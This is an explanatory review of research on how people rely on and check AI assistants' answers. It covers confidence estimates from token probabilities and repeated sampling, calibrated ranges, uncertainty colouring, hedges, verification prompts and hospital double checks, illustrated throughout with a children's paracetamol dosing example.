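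These results are consistent with complacency once we account for feedback. Players learned about every error immediately, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants without feedback showed no reliable loss of confidence after several wrong answers. A user's trust may depend more on how many errors they discover than on how many the assistant makes. Someone may stop using a good assistant after finding two errors in a week, or rely on a worse one for a year without finding any.

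### A sensible saving or a failure of attention

Checking less is sensible if people do it because each check is less likely to find an error. Some evidence suggests that people do respond to the effort required. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The effect of attitude is reasonable only if the attitude reflects how accurate the system is.

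Relying on a good system can also leave people better off overall, even if they miss some of its errors. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. Any automation bias among the radiologists did not cancel out this benefit.

But skipping checks is a sensible way to save effort only if people choose which figures to leave unchecked, and much of the evidence suggests that they don't. In the flight simulation, people noticed far more failures when the routine's reliability kept changing, although it was no more error-prone on average. People who called up the contrary readings and still followed the wrong advice saved no effort, because they had already done the checking.

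Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on whose losses count. Reading a label takes a minute of a parent's time, but the child bears most of the risk from a wrong dose. A parent who considered only their own losses would check too seldom. Someone in a hurry may also check too seldom, without weighing the risk at all, because checking is certain to take time and harm is unlikely.

Checking rarely is probably reasonable for most everyday figures from a good assistant, where a mistake means an extra trip to the shop. It is much harder to defend for medicines and large payments, because a serious loss can justify a short check even when errors are very rare. The remedy for those figures depends on the cause. People who skip a check because it takes too long will probably check more often if it becomes quicker. People who read a medicine label without noticing that it conflicts with the assistant's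 answer need a different kind of check, such as working out the volume from the strength on the bottle before they see the answer.

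## What displayed uncertainty does to reliance

Users don't have time to check every figure from a good assistant, but if they check none, they will miss the dangerous errors. An uncertainty display can help users choose which figures to check. It is any wording, score, range or colour that shows how likely an answer is to be wrong, and unlike a general disclaimer, it varies from one answer to the next. It helps only if it separates wrong answers from right ones and users then make a check that could reveal the error.

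### Estimating confidence in a figure

The most direct estimate of a model's uncertainty about a figure uses the token probabilities of its digits. If a model generates 12.5 in two pieces, giving "12" a probability of 0.9 and then ".5" a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole figure is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This takes almost no extra computation because the model already calculates these probabilities. But the estimate combines uncertainty about the amount with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model may split its probability between "12.5 mL" and "two and a half teaspoons", which are the same volume.

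A developer or user can also ask the model for a range or for how sure it is as a percentage. The model generates both as text, just as it generates the dose, so neither is guaranteed to match how often the model is right.

One way to estimate confidence without access to the model's probabilities is to ask the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree. If eight replies out of ten give 12.5 mL, the estimated confidence is 80%. The idea is that a model's answers will vary when it has no firm basis for them. Generating ten replies takes ten times as much computing as generating one.

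### When every answer rests on the same assumption

Suppose that an assistant always assumes the weaker paracetamol liquid, with 120 mg in 5 mL, and that 30% of the parents who ask have the stronger one. Once the model has written "300 ÷ 120 × 5 =", hardly anything but 12.5 can follow, so the digits might have a probability of 0.99. The model might also state that it is 99% sure, and ten repeated answers might all be 12.5 mL. But the chance that this volume is right for the parent's bottle is only

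0.99 × 0.7 ≈ 0.69

All of these estimates measure how likely the calculation is to be right given the assumed strength (0.99) and leave out how likely that assumption is to be right (0.7). A model could lower its stated confidence to allow for other strengths, but a model that can do that can also ask the parent which bottle they have.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent errors" for wrong answers that a model repeats every time. It samples 15 more answers to a question the model got wrong, and counts the error as self-consistent if all 15 mean the same as the original. A detector that looks for disagreement among answers will miss these errors almost by definition.

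Models seem to repeat the same wrong answers more often when they reason before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, an openly available model that can answer either directly or after writing out its reasoning. Each version answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general knowledge problems eight times in each mode. Althoubi then calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For example, if a model gives the wrong answer 12 four times and the wrong answer 15 twice, 7 of the 15 possible pairs of wrong answers match, or 47%.

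Reasoning made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons, across five sets of problems and both model sizes. On one set of mathematics problems, the rate of matching rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14%. Someone who asks a reasoning model the same question twice is therefore less likely to get a wrong answer, but if both answers are wrong, they are more likely to match.

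When the smaller Qwen3 model reasoned before answering, final answers with a higher token probability were wrong more often, although they were right more often when it answered directly. This may be because the final answer mostly copies a number from the reasoning, so its probability is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning was sound.

Larger models also repeat the same answer when they are wrong. Althoubi cites a study of hard science questions in which, even when more than 80% of GPT-4.1's repeated answers to a question agreed, it was wrong 48% of the time. The questions were multiple-choice, and some of the agreement came from the position of the options.

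When answers disagree, at least one is wrong, as with the elevenfold gap between antibiotic doses. Agreement is weaker evidence because matching answers could all be wrong.

### Whether a model's ranges contain the true value

If a model gives 99% ranges for 100 quantities, about 99 of the ranges should contain the true value. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested this with 500 questions that call for a rough estimate in powers of ten, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave 99% ranges, but only about 65% of them contained the true value.

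For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also built ranges from token probabilities. They added up the probabilities of the most likely powers of ten until the total passed the target probability, then used the lowest and highest of those powers as the ends of the range. If the model gave the exponents 5, 6 and 4 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the 90% range would run from exponent 4 to exponent 6.

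| Stated certainty | Ranges the model wrote that contained the true value | Ranges from token probabilities that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Asking for more certainty barely changed the ranges the model wrote, so a user who saw "99% certain" instead of "90% certain" would have learned almost nothing. Ranges from token probabilities did much better but still fell short. The other two companies did not release enough token probabilities to try this method on their models.

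A developer can also correct a model's ranges by testing it on questions with known answers. The developer measures how far each true value lies outside the model's range, finds a distance that covers 99% of the questions, and extends both ends of every new range by that distance. Epstein and colleagues found that this method, called conformal prediction, brought the share of ranges containing the true value close to the target for all three models.

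The correction works on average, and only if the new questions resemble the test questions. If every test question involved the weaker paracetamol liquid, the corrected ranges could still miss the right volume for everyone using the stronger one. A range can also contain the right answer but be too wide to use. Widening a range by a power of ten is acceptable for pennies, but a dose range whose upper end is ten times too high could lead to a fatal overdose.

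Newer models still give ranges that are too narrow, at least when they analyse data. *CausalDS* (2026) asked twelve models to estimate the size of an effect from a dataset and give a 95% range. Only 46% of the ranges from GPT-6 Astra contained the true value. Each run had about 40 such questions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the shortfall from 95% is too large to be chance. Across the models, 72% of the ranges that missed were centred close to the true value but were too narrow.

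Wider ranges would fix many of those errors, but not one that comes from a wrong assumption, such as the strength of the paracetamol.

### Colouring doubtful measurements

In their second car experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people three pairs of SUVs to compare, using a tool built on the language model GPT-3, which supplied token probabilities. One group saw the answers in plain text. Another saw measurements in red if their token probability was 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements in green. For a figure such as 47.2, the software used only the probability of "47".

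On the third pair, where the tool tended to give a wrong measurement, 26% of people who saw no colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red alone and 58% of those who saw red and green. Both groups with colours did reliably better than the group without, but the difference between 53% and 58% could easily be chance. Colours made no clear difference on the first two pairs, where the tool's answers were mostly right.

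People who saw the colours did better because they asked again. In the group without colours, 19 people asked about both cars and both measurements in their first question on the third pair. All 19 got a wrong answer, and only two asked a useful follow-up question. In the group with colours, 15 of the 31 people who started the same way asked a useful follow-up. On the second pair, where there was little reason to ask again, 5 of 24 did, so the colours led people to check mostly when they needed to.

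The experiment tested the colours under ideal conditions. A hidden prompt gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one on the third pair. The red marks therefore fell mainly on wrong figures, and anyone who asked again got correct ones, whereas an ordinary assistant may repeat the same wrong figure. Even under these ideal conditions, more than four in ten people who saw colours chose the wrong car.

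### Marking words, reasoning steps and whole answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, got a different result from colouring words. They asked 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong, and could open links or search the web before deciding.

One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for each answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each argument. The fourth saw words shaded red, with darker shades for words with lower token probability. The scores for answers and arguments came from the model's own statements.

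| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | No clear change | No clear change | 61.7% |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | No clear change | No clear change | 64.8% |

Shading words raised agreement with right answers from 82.7% to 88.6%, and with wrong answers from 51.7% to 57.3%. The shading made people more willing to accept answers in general, but no better at telling right from wrong. None of the displays reliably changed how many questions people got right.

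Showing scores for the assistant's reasoning steps led people to check its answers less, but not to agree with them more. They may have treated the diagram of those steps as a substitute for looking things up. Checking less may have been harmless, since their accuracy did not clearly fall and they searched more often when the assistant was wrong than when it was right. But an error in a dose may show up only on the label, and a diagram of the assistant's reasoning can't replace checking it.

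### Why colouring helped in only one of the experiments

Part of the explanation may be which words the researchers marked. Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only the measurements, which decided the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues shaded words throughout the answer, and a word can have a low token probability simply because several synonyms would fit. Some participants found the shading guided their attention, but others called it "visual noise". Large areas with little or no red may also have reassured people. Green marks did no visible harm in the car experiment, but they rarely fell on a wrong measurement, so the experiment couldn't show whether they create false confidence.

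The tasks also differed in how much a check could achieve. Car buyers needed only one more question to get the right measurement, while the medical questions were deliberately hard to look up. The display also had less room to increase checking in the medical study, because people opened a link for more than half of the answers even without it, whereas almost nobody asked about the cars again without colours. These differences can explain why accuracy didn't rise in the medical study, but not why shading words made people agree more.

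Calibration could explain both results. The car experiment was set up so that low confidence coincided with errors. The medical study used the model's scores without correcting them, and models are often confident when wrong. If little of a wrong answer is marked in red, people have a reason to accept it.

The two experiments differ in all these ways, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. A direct test would colour only the measurements and vary whether the colours match the errors. Two other experiments have varied how well expressions of confidence match the answers, though neither used colours or measurements.

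### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Three groups saw answers from a fictional search assistant, half of them wrong, and a fourth group had no assistant. In one of the three groups, half of the answers began with hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers added the hedges to answers at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong.

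| Group | Agreed with the assistant | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but" on half of the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but" on half of the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No assistant | 58.4% (would have agreed) | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reliably made people agree with the assistant less and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without the assistant answered slightly more questions correctly than any group that had it, but this assistant was wrong half the time, which is much worse than current assistants.

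A different pattern appears when each group's hedged answers are compared with its unhedged ones. The next table shows how often people answered correctly.

| Hedge | Assistant right, no hedge | Assistant right, hedge | Assistant wrong, no hedge | Assistant wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear, but" | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

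Here the impersonal hedge made a bigger difference than the first-person hedge. First-person hedges may have made people warier of the assistant as a whole, including its unhedged answers. When an unhedged answer was wrong, 44% of people in the first-person group still got the question right, compared with 33% of people who never saw a hedge. The first-person group was also less willing to use the assistant in future. These comparisons are exploratory, so general wariness is only a possible explanation.

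Hedges helped overall because half of the assistant's answers were wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, and a hedge on a right answer lowered it by 3.0. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, hedging every answer would change accuracy by

8.4 × (1 − *p*) − 3.0 × *p*

This is zero when *p* is about 0.74. If people responded the same way to an assistant that was right 95% of the time, hedging every answer would lower their accuracy by about 2.4 points. Even hedging 80% of the wrong answers and only 10% of the right ones would bring almost no net gain, because right answers are much more common. Such hedging could still be worthwhile for medicine doses, where acting on a wrong answer does more harm than doubting a right one. People might also take hedges more seriously if they were rare.

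People also disagreed about what a hedge meant. Most thought it meant the assistant couldn't answer the question well, and a few took it as encouragement to check. Some thought it was there to avoid liability. Someone who reads a hedge that way has little reason to treat it as information about a particular dose.

### Labels that match the answers and labels that don't

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) varied how well confidence labels matched the answers. They gave 184 people in Italy 20 multiple-choice logic puzzles. For each puzzle, people chose an answer, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. Half of the advice was wrong.

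The confidence labels were calibrated on eight puzzles, showing high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice. They were reversed on seven puzzles and showed moderate confidence on the other five. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with calibrated labels, but by only 2 points after advice with reversed labels.

Reversed confidence labels made people who had been right more likely to switch to a wrong answer when the advice was labelled confident. They also made people who had been wrong much less likely to accept correct advice when it was labelled low-confidence. Nobody told participants whether the labels were reliable, so they had little choice but to take them at face value.

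This is good evidence that people act on confidence labels, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The calibrated and reversed labels appeared with different puzzles, always in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. The experiment also had no condition without labels, so it can't show whether calibrated labels are better than none, or whether reversed ones are worse.

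Real confidence labels would rarely be fully calibrated or fully reversed. A display could assign low confidence to most errors and still assign high confidence to a dose based on the wrong bottle. People who had learned to trust the labels would then have more reason to accept that dose.

### Pharmacists checking pills

An experiment with medicines had a similar result. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists decided whether photographs of pills matched the prescribed drug. Each checked 100 photographs alone and 100 with an AI system that recommended accepting or rejecting the pills. For half of the pharmacists, the system also showed a histogram of 50 estimates of the probability that it had identified the drug correctly. A narrow green bar meant high certainty, and a wide spread of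 colours meant uncertainty.

The table shows how often pharmacists made the right decision. The photographs in the first column differed from those in the other two.

| Situation | No AI | AI without histogram | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rightly rejected a wrong drug | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI wrongly approved a wrong drug | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AI rightly approved the correct drug | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
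| AI wrongly rejected the correct drug | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues describe the histogram as a safeguard against wrong approvals, but their evidence is a difference of two decisions, which is far too small to show that it protects anyone. Each pharmacist saw only two wrong approvals, so each group of 15 made 30 such decisions. Pharmacists with the histogram got 25 of them right (83.3%), and those without it got 23 right (76.7%).

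The evidence that the histogram led to needless rejections is stronger. When the AI rightly approved a drug, pharmacists with the histogram rejected the drug about 53 times in 900, compared with about 7 times in 900 for pharmacists without it. Accuracy over all the photographs was almost the same in the two groups, at 93.1% with the histogram and 94.2% without it, but pharmacists with the histogram decided faster.

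*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same experiment and reported that the histogram indicated high certainty when the AI approved a wrong drug. The histogram therefore couldn't have warned pharmacists about those errors. If it helped at all, it may have done so by making them more cautious in general.

The histogram also raised pharmacists' trust in the system by the end of the experiment, although it had shown high certainty for the most dangerous errors. Their trust did fall more sharply with the histogram than without it after the AI wrongly approved a drug. But they learned after every decision whether the drug had been correct, and an assistant's users often lack that feedback. Trust also fell after the AI rightly rejected a wrong drug, probably because 16 of the 22 histograms in those cases showed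 mixed colours, which a pharmacist could read as a sign of a poor system.

### Which form would help with a dose

The wording of the uncertainty affects what the parent with the stronger bottle of paracetamol notices and what they can do about it.

| Form | Example | Would it expose the wrong strength? | Tests described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "12.5 mL (90% sure)" | Only if it led the parent to read the label | Villavicencio and colleagues tested scores for whole answers to yes-or-no questions |
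| Range | "10 to 15 mL" | No, because the right volume is 6 mL | Epstein and colleagues and *CausalDS* tested whether ranges were accurate, but not how people used them |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but 12.5 mL" | Only if it led the parent to read the label | Kim and colleagues tested hedges on yes-or-no questions |
| Missing fact | "12.5 mL if the label says 120 mg per 5 mL" | Yes, if the parent compares the label | None tested this form for a dose |

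Neither a percentage nor a hedge shows the parent what might be wrong. Someone who sees "90% sure" could check the arithmetic, find it correct, and feel reassured even if the mistake is elsewhere. Both work best when there is an obvious way to check the whole answer, as there was for the cars.

A range at least shows how far off the figure might be, but people can easily misread it as a set of safe choices. A range from 6 to 12.5 mL would cover both strengths of paracetamol, but each end is right for only one of them. The parent with the stronger bottle would give 625 mg by choosing the top of the range, and a parent with the weaker bottle would give only 144 mg by choosing the bottom.

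Making an answer vaguer can also raise trust. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested with 148 people different ways of handling doubtful details in AI-written answers. Removing a doubtful detail, or replacing it with a vaguer one such as "the 1950s" instead of "1950", led to more trust than highlighting it. This may be reasonable, since people had judged in advance which details were wrong, so removing them or making them vaguer left fewer errors. But the experiment measured trust, not whether people acted on wrong information, and a vague number doesn't help someone who needs an exact one, such as a parent measuring out a dose.

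Naming the missing fact directs the parent to the label. It also requires no estimate of probability, so it can work even if the model is overconfident about its calculation. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study with 18 people, provides the closest evidence. Its system pointed out parts of a long answer that deserved checking, explained why and suggested what to do. People checked more efficiently, concentrated more on the parts that mattered and found the work less demanding than with ordinary confidence cues. The system did not name missing facts in dosing questions, so applying this result to a dose is an inference.

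Naming the fact an answer depends on helps only if the assistant identifies the right one. In the tests on painkiller doses, some models did this much better than others. If an assistant listed the child's age, weight, allergies, other medicines and liver function beside every answer, people would soon skip the list as they skip a general disclaimer.

This form also works better for some errors than others. A parent can read the strength on a bottle, but can't settle a disagreement about the right antibiotic dose for a child whose kidneys have failed. For that kind of question, the assistant would help more by showing that its repeated answers gave very different doses and referring the parent to a specialist instead of offering a figure.

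## Whether prompts and second checks lead people to verify

Telling a parent that 12.5 mL is right only for the weaker paracetamol liquid won't prevent an overdose unless the parent then looks at the bottle. A verification prompt is a message or required step meant to get the user to check an answer before acting on it. Some prompts only have to be read. Others require people to answer a question, work out their own answer first, or consult a source. Hospitals often have a second person repeat the check. These steps take time whether or not the answer is right, and they can fail even when people follow them.

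### Reading a warning

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a general warning with two more demanding designs. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the US law school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

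One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer telling them to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw words with a low token probability highlighted. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer, so they had to finish the jar calculation themselves.

The table shows how often people followed advice that would have improved their own answer ("helpful") and advice that would not ("unhelpful"). For the jars, following advice means moving more than halfway toward it (a weight of advice above 0.5).

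| What people saw | Logic, helpful | Logic, unhelpful | Jars, helpful | Jars, unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| No final answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the logic questions, highlighting words and leaving out the final answer both reduced reliance on unhelpful advice, but they seem to have reduced reliance on helpful advice too. On the jar questions, people who had to finish the calculation followed good and bad advice equally often. Many may have decided the calculation wasn't worth the effort and kept their own estimate.

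The disclaimer did better on the logic questions. People who saw it were 1.62 times as likely to follow helpful advice as unhelpful advice, compared with 1.17 times for people who saw plain advice. No other design reliably improved this ratio, and the disclaimer did not reliably improve it on the jars. The one improvement is weak evidence because the researchers compared the ratio with that for plain advice 12 times, across tasks and definitions of reliance, without correcting for the number of comparisons. One result of this strength could easily be chance.

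The experiment also couldn't show whether a disclaimer leads people to verify answers, because the researchers asked participants not to use outside sources. The disclaimer could only make them more cautious. Each participant saw it four times, but someone who uses an assistant daily may see a disclaimer hundreds of times. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore it, as clinicians do with alerts.

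Telling people to check doesn't guarantee that they will, even when the source is one click away. Lyell and colleagues told medical students to look up every alert in the drug reference, but most still left out a safe medicine after a false alert.

A general warning, like a hedge, leaves the parent to guess what needs checking, while a specific one could direct them to the strength on the label. Nurses in a simulation found more errors with specific checklist steps than with general reminders, and adding a step to check the patient's identity raised detection of identity errors by 65 percentage points.

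### Answering a question

Questions are harder to skip than warnings. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Some participants had to pick out the assumptions behind each step of the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some had no extra questions.

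People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered "what if" questions accepted it most often. Only the difference between these two groups was reliable. Neither group accepted faulty work clearly more or less often than people who had no questions, so the abstract's conclusion that the assumptions task "most effectively reduced overreliance" overstates the evidence. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, those who identified assumptions were less likely to judge the work correctly than those who had no questions. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, which suggests that user ratings are a poor way to choose between prompts.

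Asking about assumptions seems well suited to catching the paracetamol error, which comes entirely from an assumption. But Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4o write the assumptions that people chose from. If an assistant's list included the child's weight and the time of the last dose but not the strength of the liquid, a careful parent could answer every question and still miss the error.

#### Questions the assistant asks before it answers

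An assistant can also ask the user for the missing fact before it calculates. This is the most direct remedy for the paracetamol dose, because it prevents the wrong number, so nobody has to notice it. The parent reads "250 mg per 5 mL" off the bottle, and the assistant uses that strength to calculate a dose of 6 mL.

But such questions may make people less careful with the rest of the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make three everyday decisions with an assistant's help, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half got an answer straight away. Two of every three answers broke a requirement shown on the screen. For example, someone who needed a lock installed within a week might get a plan with a two-week delivery time.

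The study did measure reliance, which it defined as accepting an answer without changes.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Described the error when asking for changes | 38% of wrong answers | 30% of wrong answers |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

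Answering questions about their preferences made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, by similar amounts. Some of this rise may have nothing to do with missed errors, because the assistant tailored its answers to the people who had stated their preferences and gave the others randomly chosen options. Someone who rejected a faulty plan because they preferred to install the lock themselves counts as not relying on it, even if they never noticed the problem with the delivery date. The difference in how often people described the error, 38% versus 30%, could be due to chance.

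In the group that answered questions, people described the error in 23% of cases when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and in 37% when it did not. They seem to have assumed that the assistant had dealt with whatever it had asked about.

These questions were about preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors a question about a fact would prevent. For a dose, the benefit is probably much larger than the loss of care, because the answer would be wrong without the fact. But a parent who has just typed in the strength has reason to think the assistant used it, and might be less likely to question a reply that still gave 12.5 mL. Showing the strength in the calculation would at least let the parent see which one the assistant had used.

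### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs make people think before they can follow an AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and was right on three quarters of the meals. In one design, people chose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion and could then change their choice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

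When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if it appeared immediately and 48% of the time if they first had to make their own decision, wait or click. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate suggestions and 27% of the time with one of these extra steps. Without any AI, people got the same meals right 49% of the time, so the extra steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The three steps worked about equally well.

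Over all the meals, however, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with the extra steps and 56% without them. A gain of 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. Since it rose by only 1, people must have done worse when the AI was right, by roughly

(0.25 × 19 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 5 points

If people responded the same way to an assistant that was right 95% of the time, the extra steps would lower their accuracy by about 4 points (0.05 × 19 − 0.95 × 5). The 5-point loss is a rough estimate because each average has a margin of error of several points. Still, the calculation suggests reserving such steps for answers that are especially doubtful or dangerous.

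Users also rated the designs with extra steps as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use them often, though these differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose between designs by user satisfaction could therefore pick the one whose users catch the fewest errors.

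When the AI was wrong, the steps helped people find the right ingredient whether or not they enjoy effortful thinking. Those who enjoy it improved from 8% to 29%, and the others from 9% to 26%. The researchers' concern that the steps mainly helped the first group is true only of their strictest score, which also required the best replacement.

Ghosh and colleagues built on this experiment and found no clear benefit over having no questions. They changed both the task and the thinking step, so their result doesn't refute the original, but it shows that making people think isn't enough by itself.

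#### Advice with the case or after a decision

In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) had 50 US pharmacists judge whether photographs of pills matched a prescription. For 100 photographs, the pharmacists saw an AI's assessment along with the photograph. For another 100, they decided first and saw the assessment only if it differed from their decision. The AI was right about 79% of the time, and pharmacists rated their trust in it from 0 to 100 after each decision.

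Trust differed clearly between the two orders only when the AI wrongly rejected the correct drug. Trust then fell by an average of 16 points when the AI's assessment appeared with the case and 18 points when it appeared after the pharmacist's decision. The study analysed self-rated trust, not reliance, so it doesn't show which order led pharmacists to follow fewer wrong suggestions. The two conditions also differed in how often the assessment appeared, so timing may not explain even the small difference in trust.

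Studies that did compare decisions disagree about whether advice helps more before or after people form their own judgement. Kim and colleagues cite one in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when advice came after their own judgement, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better when they had it from the start. The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds, which protects against wrong advice but loses the benefit of correct advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a third study, a trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians with AI did better than those with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

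An estimate of a medicine dose helps only if it is based on the right information. A parent who remembers giving "about two spoonfuls" of children's paracetamol would estimate 10 mL. The assistant's 12.5 mL would then look close enough, and the correct 6 mL would look too low. A parent who calculated the volume from the strength on the bottle would get 6 mL and see the conflict, but many parents would need help with the calculation. A simpler step is to write down the strength before asking and compare it with the strength in the reply.

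### Consulting a source

People can get a fact they don't have from a source, but not by thinking harder. In the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, links made people less likely to accept wrong answers, even though most participants never opened one.

Citations had a less welcome effect among physicians. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 71% of medical questions correctly alone and 83% with a language model. Where the physician and the model had disagreed, the researchers sorted the cases by whether a citation supported the model's advice.

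| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept their own answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians gave up a correct answer 65% of the time when the advice came with a supporting citation, compared with 8% when it didn't. The two kinds of advice may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap. But the two rows together suggest that physicians took a citation as a reason to agree, whether or not the advice was right.

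The difference may be that Theta's links led mostly to accurate information, whereas a citation that seems to support a wrong answer gives the reader another reason to believe it.

The same could happen with the paracetamol dose. A reliable medical website might confirm that a 20 kg child can have 300 mg, and even that this is 12.5 mL of the weaker liquid, but the parent needs the bottle's label to know which strength they have. A prompt could ask them to type in the strength printed there, which is better evidence that they read the label than ticking a box marked "I have checked".

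Even professionals holding the medicine can overlook its strength. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff gave an opioid in a simulation with deliberate hazards. Although 95% drew up the correct volume, only 55% noticed that the drug supplied was the wrong strength or form.

### Having another person check

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it, especially if the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that a double check prevents more errors than a check by one person. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, agreed that good studies were scarce, but argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals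 should continue to use independent double checks selectively.

One of the better studies, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to a single check or a double check in a simulation. One planted error was a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Nurses caught it in 7 of 21 simulations with a double check and 2 of 22 with a single check. With so few pairs, the difference could be chance, and nurses missed the error in two thirds of the simulations with a double check.

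Double checks were reliably better at finding a wrong vial, according to NursingCenter (2019). That makes sense, because anyone can spot a wrong vial by comparing it with the order. To find a dose that is wrong for the patient's weight, the second nurse has to recalculate the dose.

#### What nurses do when they double-check

Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these and barred nurses from sharing details of the medicine beforehand. Nurses double-checked 93.5% of the 3,563 doses but did so independently for only 36 (1%). In nearly all the other double checks, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, such as the name of the drug.

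When policy required a double check, errors were about as common with one (72 per 100 doses) as without one (71 per 100). Many of these errors were minor departures from the order or the hospital's procedures. The average check took the second nurse more than six minutes. The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence about whether independent checks work. It does show that a hospital can get nearly everyone to carry out a second check and see no benefit.

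When double-checking was optional, doses that nurses double-checked had fewer errors (29 per 100, compared with 37). Perhaps nurses check more thoroughly when they have a reason to doubt a dose. But because they chose which doses to check, the doses may also have differed in other ways.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons checks don't happen as planned. It also notes that a record of a completed check doesn't show that the check was independent. In the opioid simulation, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check, and fewer than half checked the dose.

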